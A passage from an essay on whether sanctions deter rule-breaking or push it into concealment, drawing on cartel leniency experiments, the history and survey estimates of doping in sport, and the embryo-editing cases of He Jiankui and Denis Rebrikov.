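Leniency also led to more distrust afterwards. Nearly 40 per cent of cartels convicted under a fine without leniency re-formed at once, but members almost never formed a cartel again after one had betrayed the other under leniency.

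The plain fine discouraged many cartels, but those that formed charged more, and the average price rose. Some of this may be selection, since without a law many students agreed on a high price only to undercut it straight away, and the fine may have put them off. The rise was also partly due to cartel members using the authority to discipline each other. When one member cheated on the agreement, the other reported the cartel in 29 per cent of cases, paying 200 points to make the cheat pay too. In an extra version in which nobody could report, the average cartel price in Rome was 3.6, compared with 5.0 when reporting was possible.

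Under the reward, students formed 120 cartels and reported 118 of them in the first round, usually while undercutting their partner. They also tried to form cartels more often than under leniency. Many seem to have formed cartels in order to be paid for reporting them. Even so, this was the only version in which the average price was significantly lower than with no law.

### Certainty against severity

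*Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2011) reports a follow-up with 256 students in Rome, which reused some of the earlier sessions. It concludes nearly the opposite of what Beccaria and Becker both gave reasons to think, that certainty deters better than severity.

In one experiment, students faced either a fine of 200 points with a 10 per cent risk of detection or a fine of 1,000 points with a 2 per cent risk. The expected penalty was 20 points per round in both cases, ignoring the chance that a cartel member reported the cartel. Students tried to form cartels less often under the larger, less likely fine, whether or not leniency was available. With leniency, the difference was nine percentage points.

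This probably depends on each cartel member having a partner who knows everything and can expose him, which is not the case in many other offences. A larger fine makes betrayal more frightening. With leniency and a fine of 1,000, the rate at which students attempted cartels was nearly 50 percentage points lower than with no law, even when the authority had no chance of detecting a cartel by itself. Raising that chance to 2 per cent made no significant difference. Without leniency, a partner had much less reason to talk, and the same increase in detection cut attempts by 16 points. Severe fines therefore worked so well partly because partners could report each other, which made punishment more likely. The result should carry over to companies where several people know about a breach and any of them would gain by reporting it, but it has little bearing on a violator who works alone.

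A fine of 1,000 also discouraged cartels, by roughly half as much, when there was neither leniency nor any chance of detection. This is difficult to explain with any economic theory, because nobody would have paid anything unless a member chose to incriminate himself. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that the fine worked as a symbol by marking the cartel as illegal. The instructions for the version with no law had not mentioned illegality.

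The follow-up also comes closest to testing whether heavier sanctions silence people. Under the plain fine, a betrayed member who reported the cartel got his revenge but had to pay the fine as well. Betrayed members reported in 12 of 61 cases when the fine was 200 points, and in 9 of 101 when it was 1,000. This fits the argument, with revenge in place of recognition, but the numbers are small and the fit is imperfect. Eight of the nine reports at the higher fine came from the version in which the authority never detected a cartel by itself, so those students gave up 1,000 points, as much as they had started with, to punish someone who was otherwise safe.

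Harsher sanctions may also change how likely violators are to be caught. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, found that when people had deliberately chosen the sanction, enforcers set higher detection probabilities for higher sanctions. Potential offenders did not anticipate this, and their average estimate of the risk hardly changed. If violators outside the laboratory are equally inattentive, the extra monitoring will catch more of them without deterring them first.

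According to *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015), higher fines may also make people less willing to punish when the law leaves it uncertain whether there was a violation, and this reluctance weakens deterrence. This is a version of Becker's point about juries, and it would apply to any red line whose wording leaves room for dispute.

Research on real crime does not clearly support either side. Hörisch and Strassmair, drawing on a survey of that literature, write that the severity and probability of punishment usually both reduce crime, though not in every study. They also caution that researchers using field data often have only totals for whole populations, and that many crimes never reach the statistics.

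### What a few euros cannot reproduce

The stakes in these experiments were small. The largest payment in the Innsbruck contest, 800 Taler, was worth 96 cents. The 1,000-point fine in the cartel game was worth €5, and the average participant in Rome received about €24. A student who is not bothered by losing 96 cents might be terrified of prison or bankruptcy, or might go to far greater lengths to hide. The weak effect of fines in Innsbruck is therefore poor evidence about sanctions that could ruin someone.

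Recognition is even harder to reproduce. Participants in the cartel game interacted anonymously through computers, and nobody would have admired a student for evading an imaginary tax. An experimenter could offer a bonus to anyone who announces his breach and then raise the fine. This would at least test whether people start hiding their breaches before they stop committing them. But the bonus would be a known sum, whereas a scientist who reveals a forbidden first cannot be sure whether his colleagues will celebrate or condemn him.

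Laboratory participants also know far more about their risks than real violators do. The Innsbruck students had a printed table that gave the probability of detection for every combination of efforts, although they still had to guess what the other side would do. In the cartel game, members were safe from prosecution as soon as the computer assigned them new partners. A company that hides a real breach may have to worry about being caught for years, which makes concealment less attractive than it looks in a game lasting an hour or two.

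### Red lights, cartels and tax audits

Running a red light is a useful contrast because drivers do it in public and can't easily hide it. In *The response of criminals and noncriminals to fines*, Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote used traffic data from Israel and San Francisco to show that violations fell sharply when the fine went up. Younger drivers and people with older cars responded more strongly. Drivers with convictions for violent or property offences ran more red lights than others, but a higher fine reduced their violations by the same proportion.

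These drivers committed fewer violations, as the theory predicts when hiding is difficult. The Innsbruck taxpayers could hide, and heavier fines neither significantly reduced their evasion nor significantly increased their hiding. The stakes may explain the difference between the two groups better than the opportunity to hide does, since a traffic fine is much more painful than the loss of a euro.

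The most informative legal changes for cartels have concerned the treatment of those who confess. The United States revised its leniency policy in 1993, and the European Union introduced one in 1996. Nobody knows how many cartels exist, so economists must infer deterrence from the ones that are discovered. If a policy makes cartels easier to catch and also discourages new ones, discoveries should jump at first and later decline. Bigoni and colleagues report that, using such indirect methods, Miller found that the American reform had increased deterrence, while Brenner found no significant increase after the European one.

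Leniency more than halved the number of cartels in the laboratory, which agrees with the American result but not the European one. One possible explanation comes from the follow-up experiment, in which leniency deterred more cartels when the fine was large. A confession threatens the other members only if they then face a serious penalty. Testing this explanation would require comparing the sanctions that cartels expected in the two places.

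Laboratory and field results seemed to conflict most clearly on tax audits. In earlier experiments, people became considerably more honest after an audit or a conviction, but studies of real taxpayers found hardly any such effect. Bayer and Sutter think the results differed because participants in the earlier experiments had no way to hide. After a conviction, they could only become honest or run the same risk again. When the Innsbruck students could buy concealment, many chose it over honesty, and their compliance barely improved, much like that of real taxpayers.

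An experiment in Minnesota, which Bayer and Sutter also describe, suggests that the threat of an audit can affect people differently. Randomly chosen taxpayers received a letter warning that their 1994 returns would be examined more closely. Those on low and middle incomes then declared more tax, but those on high incomes declared less. This may be because wealthier people can afford better advice on what to declare and how to defend it. However, the letter was vague, and the researchers could not tell how recipients had interpreted it.

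Even a precise letter would have left the main question open, because researchers can compare the tax people declare before and after a warning, but taxpayers will not reveal what they spend on hiding the rest. When Bayer and Sutter wrote, they knew of no field study that had measured how tax rates or fines affect this spending. The field evidence fits their explanation, but nobody had observed real taxpayers responding to a conviction by hiding more carefully.

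## Doping in sport: open use, bans and hidden use

There is better evidence of hidden doping than of most other hidden offences, because athletes have to provide blood and urine samples and researchers have designed surveys in which an honest answer cannot incriminate anyone. The history of doping is also useful because it begins before cycling banned the drugs, when riders had little reason to conceal them.

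### Riders who talked to reporters

During the 1924 Tour de France, the brothers Henri and Francis Pélissier and a third rider, Maurice Ville, dropped out and talked to Albert Londres of *Le Petit Parisien*. They showed him cocaine for their eyes, chloroform for their gums and several boxes of pills. Francis later claimed they had been teasing a reporter who knew nothing about cycling. Even so, none of them seems to have worried about the consequences if readers believed them.

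Athletics banned stimulants at its events in 1928, according to the International Cycling Union's history *40 Years Of Fighting Against Doping* (2001). Cycling was slower to ban them, and the Tour de France's 1930 rule book reportedly only reminded riders that the organisers would not supply their drugs. In 1949 the Italian champion Fausto Coppi said publicly that he raced on amphetamines.

Jacques Anquetil, who won the Tour five times between 1957 and 1964, was even more open. According to Charlie Connelly in *The New European*, he told *France Dimanche* in 1964, "Yes, I dope myself." France made doping an offence the following year. Cyclingnews' *Remembering Jacques Anquetil* calls this freedom to talk a privilege that later champions did not have. But the former rider Jean Bobet, quoted by Cycling Legends, admired Anquetil in 1957 and became disillusioned over the next four years, both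 because Anquetil took drugs and because he admitted it to the press. Some people in cycling evidently disapproved of open doping before any French law punished it.

### A small fine, a few tests and a death

France's law of June 1965 set a fine of 500 to 5,000 francs for knowingly doping, and let courts ban an athlete from competition for up to five years. Refusing a test could lead to a year in prison. Lesein (1989), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires culturelles*, a French Senate report, describes how the law led to few penalties. Between June 1966 and June 1967, judges dealt with 17 cases, imposing eight fines, dropping six cases and acquitting in three. The fines totalled 3,400 francs, an average of 200 francs across all 17 cases, and any punishment came almost two years after the offence.

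Prosecutors also had to prove intent. In 1969 the appeal court in Bordeaux acquitted a cyclist whose sample contained amphetamines. He had admitted taking the drug but denied that he meant to dope, and the court held that the law did not cover medicines prescribed purely to treat an illness. A rider could therefore admit taking a drug quite safely if he described it as treatment.

Testers first came to the Tour in 1966, in Bordeaux, but word had spread and many riders had already left their hotels. Raymond Poulidor, the first rider tested, recalled that the testers did not seal the bottles or check his identity. The next day the riders got off their bicycles and walked in protest. In September 1967 Anquetil broke the record for the distance ridden in an hour, then refused to give a urine sample, so the record was not officially recognized. According to Scientific American's *When-if Ever-Was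 Cycling Drug-Free?*, a 1971 article still quoted him as saying that everyone in cycling doped and that those who denied it were liars. Testing made some riders evasive, but not all of them stopped talking openly about doping.

Public opinion hardened against doping after July 1967, when the British rider Tom Simpson collapsed and died on Mont Ventoux with amphetamines in his jersey pocket. France's sports minister then handed most of the work of policing doping to the sports federations, which made every licence holder promise not to dope and to accept tests. The federations could fine or relegate a rider immediately, without going to court. That year they carried out 68 tests and punished all eight athletes who tested positive.

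The law, the tests and Simpson's death came within about two years, so we cannot tell from the dates alone which ended the open talk. A severe penalty is an unlikely cause, since nobody was yet imposing one. The earlier worked example suggests why a light one might have been enough. A cyclist of Coppi's time probably gained very little from admitting to amphetamines, and may have been open mainly because hiding was not worth the trouble. If recognition is zero and the other numbers in the example stay the same, he stops talking at a sanction of 1.25 instead of 8.75, but goes on doping up to 15. If the harm to him from being known as a doper exceeds 1, he hides even without a sanction.

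The test results that followed are hard to interpret. In 1966, 32.5 per cent of 37 French tests were positive, but by 1975 only 1 per cent of 1,134 were. Riders may have given up drugs or learned to hide them. Testers had also changed how they chose athletes. The 1965 law allowed tests only on athletes who seemed to have doped, whereas federations usually tested the leading finishers and others drawn by lot.

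Lesein gives reasons to suspect that athletes hid their doping. As laboratories improved, athletes moved to more toxic drugs and took others to mask them. Scientists who reanalysed samples from the 1980 Moscow Olympics concluded that 134 of the 564 athletes tested should have faced sanctions for testosterone, which the laboratory had not looked for during the Games.

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), founded in 1999, wrote the World Anti-Doping Code for all Olympic sports. From 2004 the Code set a standard ban of two years for a first serious offence, and from 2015 a revision doubled this to four years for intentional use. Under the Code, an admission is enough evidence for a ban. But active athletes had largely stopped discussing their own doping long before these bans, so the bans cannot explain why they stopped.

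Sanctions may help to explain why concealment lasts. In 2007 the Danish cyclist Bjarne Riis confessed that he had used a banned blood-boosting hormone when he won the 1996 Tour de France. The eight-year limit for disciplinary action had already passed. Other members of his old team were confessing that week, so he may also have expected somebody to expose him.

### How to survey people who have reason to lie

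The *randomised response* method lets researchers estimate how many people in a group have done something without learning who they are. *Doping in two elite athletics competitions assessed by randomized-response surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) reports the use of a version of it in 2011. Each athlete thought of someone whose date of birth he knew. If the date fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, he said whether that person was born in the first half of the year. If it fell later in the month, he said whether he himself had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. A tablet recorded only yes or no, so nobody else could tell which question he had answered.

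Suppose that 1,200 athletes take part and 360 of them, or 30 per cent, have doped. About a third, 400 athletes, get the birthday question, and half of those say yes. The other 800 get the doping question, and 240 of them say yes. The researcher sees 440 yeses. She knows that about 200 must come from birthdays, so she attributes the remaining 240 to doping and divides by 800, which gives 30 per cent. In general, if *y* is the share of all athletes who say yes, the estimate is

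(*y* − 1/6) ÷ 2/3.

The protection is good but incomplete. Of the 440 athletes who say yes, 300 have doped. Of those 300, 240 got the doping question and 60 got the birthday question and happened to say yes to it. A yes raises the chance that an athlete has doped from 30 to 68 per cent. An athlete who senses this may say no even when the true answer is yes. If 60 of the 240 dopers who get the doping question lie, the estimate falls to 22.5 per cent.

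Careless answers can have the opposite effect, because they pull the estimate towards 50 per cent. If everybody taps yes or no at random, 600 say yes and the estimate is 50 per cent, however many athletes dope. Random answers therefore exaggerate doping wherever fewer than half of the athletes dope.

### Half the field, a fifth or a tenth

Ulrich and colleagues surveyed 2,167 athletes at the athletics world championships in Daegu, South Korea, and at the Pan-Arab Games in Doha. They estimated that 43.6 per cent of the athletes in Daegu and 57.1 per cent of those in Doha had doped in the past year. Official tests were positive for only 0.5 and 3.6 per cent, according to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*.

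Both estimates are uncomfortably close to the 50 per cent that random answers would give, but random answers could not have pushed the Doha figure above 50. A control question at Doha about ordinary dietary supplements gave 70.1 per cent, in line with other research. Ulrich and colleagues recalculated the results under different assumptions about lying and guessing, and concluded that at least 30 per cent of the athletes at Daegu and 45 per cent at Doha had doped.

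The main criticism came partly from within the team. Andrea Petróczi, a co-author of the 2018 paper, had run a different survey at the same events. Athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. In *Hidden figures* (2022), Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues estimated from these answers that 21.2 per cent of athletes at Daegu and 10.6 per cent at Doha had doped. They also calculated that nearly a third of the Daegu athletes had not followed the instructions, and noted that most comparable studies of elite sport estimated doping rates between zero and 25 per cent.

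Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) replied in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* that the counting survey's estimate of supplement use at Doha, 8.6 per cent, was hardly credible because other studies find about 70 per cent. They suspected that athletes had lost count while adding up the true statements in their heads. A model that allows for this raised the doping estimates to at least 36.7 and 39.9 per cent. Under the same model, if 55 per cent of athletes had doped, Petróczi's analysis would have reported 11.2 per cent. They added that many of the lower estimates came from national or regional events, where athletes may have less reason to dope.

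The reply gives more reason to doubt the low estimates than to accept the high ones. The alternative model fits the Doha answers better than Petróczi's does, but fits the Daegu answers worse. The two methods also disagreed in another study that Petróczi and colleagues describe. Both gave estimates of about 60 per cent for the use of certain supplements among the same people, but their estimates for doping were 55.4 and 12.8 per cent.

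Blood samples can give an estimate of doping that doesn't depend on athletes' honesty. In *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes*, Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020) analysed samples from everyone who competed at the world championships in Daegu in 2011 and Moscow in 2013. They combined seven blood measurements into a score and calculated how the scores would be distributed if nobody doped and if everybody took small doses of erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells. They then estimated the share of dopers from where the real scores fell between these two distributions. The estimate for endurance athletes was 18 per cent in 2011 and 15 per cent in 2013, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

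| Estimate (95% confidence interval) | Daegu, 2011 | Doha, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive drug tests | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Randomised question, Ulrich and colleagues | 43.6% (39.4–47.9) | 57.1% (52.4–61.8) |
| Counting survey, Petróczi and colleagues | 21.2% (9.7–32.7) | 10.6% (1.8–19.4) |
| Counting survey, reanalysed by Ulrich and colleagues | at least 36.7% | at least 39.9% |
| Blood doping, endurance events only, Faiss and colleagues | 18% (14–22) | no data |

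The blood figure leaves out steroids, stimulants, sprinters and throwers, so it is compatible with either survey. But it is hard to reconcile with the official tests catching most dopers. Even the lower survey estimate for Daegu implies that about forty athletes had doped in the past year for every one who tested positive there.

*Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure for sport in general. It pooled 34 studies and estimated that 14.1 per cent of competitive athletes in multi-sport samples had doped in the past year, with an interval from 8.9 to 21.1 per cent. About 1 per cent of official tests are positive each year. The pooled figure is rough because, in the studies that checked, an average of 29 per cent of participants had not followed the instructions. These figures don't show the effect of the four-year ban,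 because nobody has repeated the same survey at comparable events before and after 2015.

### Hiding as teamwork

A cyclist with a serious doping habit needs a supplier and often a doctor, and his room-mate will probably notice. In 1998, customs officers near the Belgian border stopped a Festina team masseur whose car was full of EPO, growth hormone and other drugs. Police then proved organised doping at two teams in that year's Tour de France, although no rider in the race failed an ordinary drug test. Several teams left the race in protest at the police searches. Christophe Bassons, a former Festina rider, later spoke out against doping in the Tour, and doing so ended his career.

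Employers also discouraged confession. When French police questioned riders from the Cofidis team in 2004, the team immediately sacked two who confessed but initially kept a third who insisted he was innocent. He may well have been, but a guilty rider would have noticed that denial was safer for his job. Talking could also put innocent colleagues out of work. After newspapers published the riders' statements, the sponsor withdrew the whole team from racing for more than a month, leaving about fifty employees unsure of their jobs.

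The same month, Lance Armstrong, who was then hiding his own doping, told *L'Équipe* that a rider who broke the rules had no right to a second chance. The US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) has the quotation on its website. A hidden violator who expects to escape punishment loses nothing by calling for it to be severe, and doing so makes him look innocent.

In Russia, the state ran a scheme to hide athletes' doping. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor who investigated for WADA, concluded in 2016 that more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports had been involved in it or benefited from it. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, laboratory staff passed urine samples through a hole in the wall at night, and security officers opened the supposedly tamper-proof bottles so that the contents could be swapped for clean urine. The Moscow laboratory involved in the scheme had also analysed the 2013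 blood samples for Faiss and colleagues, which is a reason to trust that year's figure less than the one from Daegu.

So many people knew about the Russian scheme that it could hardly have lasted a month if each had an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing it. It ran for years, probably because these people had more to fear from their own side than from WADA. It collapsed when a few insiders, including the Moscow laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, went abroad and talked.

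### Shorter bans for those who talk

The World Anti-Doping Code offers shorter bans to encourage athletes to admit doping and inform on others. An athlete who admits to doping before any test or accusation, when there is no other reliable evidence, can have the ban cut by up to half. One who helps to convict others can have up to three-quarters of the ban suspended, and WADA can agree to more in exceptional cases. An athlete who admits the charge promptly after being caught can have a four-year ban shortened by one year.

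The discount for an unprompted confession is too small to attract many people. An athlete facing a four-year ban can accept two years for certain, or keep quiet and risk four. If he cares only about the average length of the ban, confessing makes sense only when he thinks his chance of being caught is above 50 per cent. Even with a three-quarters reduction, the threshold is 25 per cent. The cartel experiments produced many confessions, but they made a far better offer, since a member who reported alone paid nothing. An athlete who confesses also loses results under the Code, and may lose sponsors whatever the Code offers.

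Offering shorter bans in exchange for testimony works better once investigators have frightened potential witnesses. In 2012 USADA banned Armstrong for life, largely on the testimony of former team-mates. Several who were still racing received six-month bans in return. Federal investigators had already questioned people from the team, so the riders had good reason to think the secret would come out anyway.

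The United States took another approach with the Rodchenkov Anti-Doping Act of 2020. It threatens doctors, coaches, suppliers and officials who conspire to dope athletes at major international events with up to ten years in prison, but it exempts the athletes and protects whistleblowers. France had moved in a similar direction in 1989, when Lesein's committee examined a bill that removed criminal penalties for athletes who doped and kept them for those who encouraged it. This approach frightens the people who help an athlete hide his doping, and it leaves the athlete, who is the best witness, free to talk to prosecutors, although he may still lose his career. The first person convicted under the American law, a therapist in Texas who had supplied Olympic athletes, was sentenced to three months in prison.

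### The Enhanced Games

The Enhanced Games, held in Las Vegas in May 2026, encouraged performance-enhancing drugs instead of banning them and paid every competitor, according to Folsom (2026), in *Enhanced Games Announces Swimming Events and Prize Money Format*. The organisers had promoted the event with claims of widespread secret doping, as *Health and Performance Challenges in the Era of Human Enhancement* notes, and so had used the disputed surveys as advertising.

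Some athletes at the Enhanced Games doped openly. *ESPN's E60 Documentary Examines The Enhanced Games And The Impact Of PEDs* (Pelshaw, 2026) reports that the American swimmer Cody Miller and several others let ESPN film them from their training in Abu Dhabi, while they were taking the drugs, through to the competition. An Olympic swimmer would hardly have allowed that at an ordinary training camp. But these athletes had volunteered for an event that made its money from their openness, so their behavior is weak evidence of what the average secret doper would do if the bans disappeared.

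Their openness also brought sanctions. In 2025 World Aquatics, swimming's international federation, barred from its competitions anyone who takes part in or endorses an event that embraces prohibited drugs. Sebastian Coe, the president of World Athletics, had already warned that athletes who joined would receive long bans. In 1981, as a young Olympic champion, he had demanded lifetime bans for dopers. The swimming rule applies even to competitors who take no drugs. A doped swimmer at the world championships is punished only if he is caught, whereas one who races in Las Vegas is almost certain to be excluded. An athlete close to retirement loses little from exclusion, and a guaranteed payment may easily make up for it. One with an Olympics ahead of him has more to lose, so doping in secret remains the better choice for him.

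Allowing doping at the Enhanced Games did not make the performances respectable. The Australian Olympic champion Ariarne Titmus joked that the athletes might as well "put fins on" (Frodyma, 2026, *Ariarne Titmus on Enhanced Games*). Murphy (2026), in *The Enhanced Games is betting big on steroids*, counted one world record beaten, while BioBioChile's *Con doparse no basta* (2026) counted none, though no federation would have recognised such a record.

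Doping fits the argument about boastful violators least well here. He Jiankui wanted people to know what he had done because the forbidden act was itself the achievement. An athlete's achievement is winning, and doping makes a win worth less. Athletes also have reason to keep a useful drug secret from rivals, who might copy them. Long bans probably make athletes more careful, but many would hide their doping even without long bans.

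Petróczi and colleagues describe similar evidence from a survey of German elite athletes. When asked directly, 0.2 per cent admitted doping, compared with 6.8 per cent under a randomised method. For illegal drugs, the figure was 7 per cent with either method, so the athletes were more willing to admit breaking the criminal law than cheating at their sport.

Even at the Enhanced Games, competitors could gain by appearing clean. The American swimmer Hunter Armstrong said he had raced without drugs (Stewart, 2026, *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games*), and BioBioChile reported that clean athletes took many of the prizes. There is no reason to doubt him. But a clean swimmer who beats doped rivals earns admiration that a doped winner does not, so an athlete there could benefit from taking drugs and denying it, even though the event would not have punished the doping or the denial.

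## Embryo editing: He Jiankui, Rebrikov and those who came after

Embryo editing should suit the argument better than doping does, but there are few cases. He Jiankui is the only scientist to have announced the birth of babies from edited embryos. Denis Rebrikov is the best-known scientist to have said he would do the same, and several American companies have started working towards it in the past few years.

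### What He Jiankui hid, and for how long

Disapproval alone seems to have stopped one Chinese embryo researcher from talking to the press. In 2015 Junjiu Huang, a stem-cell scientist in Guangzhou, published the first experiment that used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, on human embryos. The embryos were abnormal, and he soon destroyed them without trying to create a child. Scientists abroad condemned him anyway. According to MIT Technology Review's *Years before CRISPR babies, this man was the first* (2018), he then gave no interviews for three and a half years, and when a reporter finally met him, he said he did not remember the criticism.

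In March 2017 He Jiankui took a proposal for a trial to produce HIV-resistant babies to a hospital ethics committee, and cited a new report by the US National Academy of Sciences as American approval. The report had said that no country was ready, and that the birth of a gene-edited baby might be acceptable only for serious disease and after safety studies. He Jiankui believed the work could win him a Nobel Prize.

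Specialists might have guessed what He Jiankui was doing. He attended a workshop in Berkeley on the ethics of editing embryos, and one of his students wrote to Kiran Musunuru, a gene-editing scientist in Pennsylvania, to ask whether the method was safe, which hardly matters for embryos that a laboratory will destroy within days. But he said nothing in public, and his university later maintained that it had known nothing. His team transferred edited embryos to a woman in about February 2018. That October, Huang still thought it unlikely that anyone was attempting this.

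He Jiankui planned to announce the babies himself. He gave exclusive interviews to the Associated Press, whose photographer was in his laboratory on 10 October 2018, and recorded a series of video statements. He was also due to speak at the Hong Kong summit in late November, and Musunuru suspects that he planned to reveal the babies at the end of his talk, as Steve Jobs used to do with new Apple products. The news leaked just before the meeting, and he rushed the videos onto YouTube. The press reported the breach first, but the leak probably did little more than bring forward an announcement he had already prepared.

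If He Jiankui took the written rules at face value, fear of punishment cannot explain his secrecy, because China's 2003 ban carried no penalties. But the ban did forbid fertility clinics to start a pregnancy with a modified embryo, so anyone in authority who learned of the project in 2017 could have stopped it, which was no longer possible once the twins were born.

The earlier worked example leaves out this motive because its authority punishes breaches but never prevents them. Suppose the sanction is zero, the other numbers are unchanged, and the authority blocks one in five of the projects it hears about in advance. A finished and famous breach is worth 10 to the violator, so announcing it beforehand lowers his expected payoff by 2, while secrecy until then lowers it by 1. He therefore keeps the project secret until it is finished and then boasts about it. A milder penalty would not make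 him speak sooner, because the penalty is already zero.

The university fired He Jiankui, and in January 2019 a reporter saw him on his balcony there, with armed guards in the hall. At the end of December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for what NPR (2023) translates as "illegal medical practices". It also fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*. The court used a general offence to punish conduct for which the specific ban set no penalty. He Jiankui had therefore announced the births without facing a known prison term, and his boast is evidence of what a violator does when he expects little punishment and a good deal of applause.

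The prosecution limited what outsiders learned. At the summit, He Jiankui had mentioned a second pregnancy, and the court later confirmed that a third edited child had been born. But he stopped answering questions, and a year after the announcement William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist who had talked with him many times, complained that the story was "cloaked in secrecy". Little was publicly known about the children's health in March 2022, according to *As creator of 'CRISPR babies' nears release from prison* (Cohen, 2022). The families' privacy justifies some of this silence, but other scientists could learn very little about the safety of a procedure that its inventor had been eager to publicise.

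### Rebrikov's plan

Rebrikov ran a genome-editing laboratory at the Kulakov Centre in Moscow, Russia's largest state fertility clinic. In October 2018, about a month before He Jiankui's announcement, he described his experiments on unviable embryos to a full auditorium of 500 at a conference in Kazan. Cohen reports in *Embattled Russian scientist sharpens plans to create gene-edited babies* that the audience asked about technique and nobody raised ethics. Soon after the scandal over He's work, Rebrikov told a Russian publication that his group would also try to produce HIV-resistant children.

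Few people abroad noticed Rebrikov until *Nature* interviewed him in June 2019. He planned to disable CCR5, a gene whose protein lets HIV into cells, in the embryos of women with HIV, and hoped to implant the first edited embryos by the end of the year. The health ministry had not yet clarified its rules, and he was tempted to go ahead before it did if he was sure the procedure was safe. "I think I'm crazy enough to do it," he said in the interview, which *Scientific American* reprinted.

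Rebrikov sounded more cautious a week later. In Cohen's *Russian geneticist answers challenges to his plan to make gene-edited babies*, he said he did not want to proceed without approval from ethics committees and regulators. He expected to get it within a couple of months, and no official had told him to stop. His real difficulty was finding patients. He wanted women whose HIV did not respond to drugs, and he agreed that there were perhaps 30 in the country and that only some of them would want a baby.

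Rebrikov never found one. In July he switched to GJB2, a gene in which a common mutation causes deafness. When both parents have two faulty copies, all their embryos will inherit the condition, so a clinic cannot select a healthy one. Critics objected that deafness is not fatal and that children with this mutation do well with cochlear implants, devices that stimulate the hearing nerve.

On 5 September Rebrikov told the Russian magazine *N+1* that a first couple had joined. *In edit mode* (Loseva, 2019) calls the woman Alina. By the end of the month she had put off having a child. She already had a deaf daughter, feared for her job if she took maternity leave again, and was waiting for her own cochlear implant. She said she had not signed a consent form. Rebrikov told *Nature* that her decision was a one-month pause.

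In October the health ministry said that permitting clinical use of embryo editing would be "premature and irresponsible". It had in effect refused Rebrikov before he applied, without threatening him. Igor Korobko, the ministry official responsible for biomedical innovation, told Cohen that the plan was "not prohibited", though he doubted that an ethics committee would approve it. Existing rules made it illegal to create embryos for research, but Rebrikov could argue that he was treating a couple.

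On 17 October, Rebrikov e-mailed *Nature* that he had begun editing eggs from women with normal hearing to look for unwanted mutations. He had postponed his application to the ministry. He said he would "definitely not transfer an edited embryo" without the regulator's permission, according to Scientific American's *Russian "CRISPR Baby" Scientist Has Started Editing Genes in Human Eggs*. He also said he had not given up on CCR5.

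### Did he withdraw?

Rebrikov did not renounce the plan then or after He Jiankui went to prison. In July 2020 he predicted in *How to change the embryo genome* (Rebrikov, 2020) that the first treatments of this kind would reach the clinic within a few years. Later that year an international commission concluded that the technique was still unsafe. Rebrikov told *New Scientist* that he was "still planning" to correct the deafness mutation so that a deaf couple could have a hearing child (Robitzki, *Russian Scientist Still Plotting to Create More CRISPR Babies*).

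By May 2021 the laboratory was in trouble, as one of its researchers told a public conference in Moscow. The team could cut the gene efficiently but could rarely get the cell to adopt the corrected sequence. In the first round of experiments, every embryo had lost one copy of chromosome 13 or a large piece of it. The team had no donated eggs with the mutation, so it could not practise the actual repair and was instead trying to put the mutation into healthy eggs. No couple was willing to take part. The researcher thought that two more years of work were needed (Spasskaya, 2021, *News of the "deaf project"*).

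Rebrikov was more optimistic the following March. "We're confident that we can move on to real clinical use," he told *Science*, in a passage the Genetic Literacy Project reprinted.

His clinic, the Kulakov Centre, also tried to patent the method, in an application specifying that the edited embryos should not be grown beyond about the fifth day. Russian law doesn't allow patents on ways of modifying human germline cells, the cells that pass genes to the next generation. The clinic argued that the exclusion did not apply because an embryo on its first day contains only the precursors of such cells. The patent office rejected this because the change would still reach the germline of any person who developed from the embryo, according to Роспатент's *Заключение коллегии по результатам рассмотрения возражения*. The clinic made its argument openly to a government board, which is close to the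 opposite of concealment.

The most recent evidence is weaker, because it comes from an undated summary of a talk that Rebrikov apparently gave in 2025. *Воскрешение вымерших и генетические манипуляции* (Ребриков) describes clinical editing as forbidden for now and in need of many more years of testing. According to the summary, his university was instead working with the Kulakov Centre and a hearing clinic to help couples in which both partners carry a GJB2 mutation select unaffected embryos, and ten healthy children had been born in three years. Embryo selection gave him lawful work to announce, although it cannot help deaf couples who have no unaffected embryos to choose from.

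Rebrikov postponed his plan in October 2019 but did not withdraw it. He kept arguing for it until at least 2022, while the laboratory work continued, and eventually talked about it as something for the distant future. There is no evidence that he ever transferred an edited embryo.

### Why he held back

He Jiankui's sentence cannot have caused Rebrikov's promise not to proceed without permission, because Rebrikov made the promise more than ten weeks before the Chinese court sentenced He. This rules out the explanation that would best fit the argument about sanctions. Rebrikov also kept talking after the sentence.

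Fear of punishment may still have influenced Rebrikov. By June 2019 He Jiankui had lost his post and was under investigation, and Rebrikov said he was seeking approvals partly to reduce the chance of being punished. But this fear made him more open, because a researcher who wants permission has to tell the authority what he intends to do. At a meeting in Moscow, he argued that researchers should not be held responsible if an experiment that regulators approved goes wrong.

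Rebrikov's opponents saw that asking for permission shifted responsibility to the ministry. In a Bloomberg report that The Moscow Times republished, Sergey Kutsev, the ministry's chief geneticist, said that He Jiankui had worked in secret and answered for it personally, whereas Rebrikov was "making all of us responsible". Another critic thought Rebrikov could not lose, because he could blame the ministry if it refused. A heavier penalty for unauthorised work can encourage scientists to declare their plans early if there is an authority to ask and they think they have a reasonable chance of approval, as Rebrikov did in 2019.

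Ordinary deference to a regulator explains Rebrikov's promise well, but a shortage of patients explains why he had made no attempt by then. He could not find a woman with HIV who met his criteria, and then Alina dropped out for reasons unrelated to the law. The technical failures of 2021 would also have stopped a careful scientist. He had no permission, no patients and no working method, and each was reason enough not to proceed, so his restraint is almost no evidence of how he would have responded to a threat of prison.

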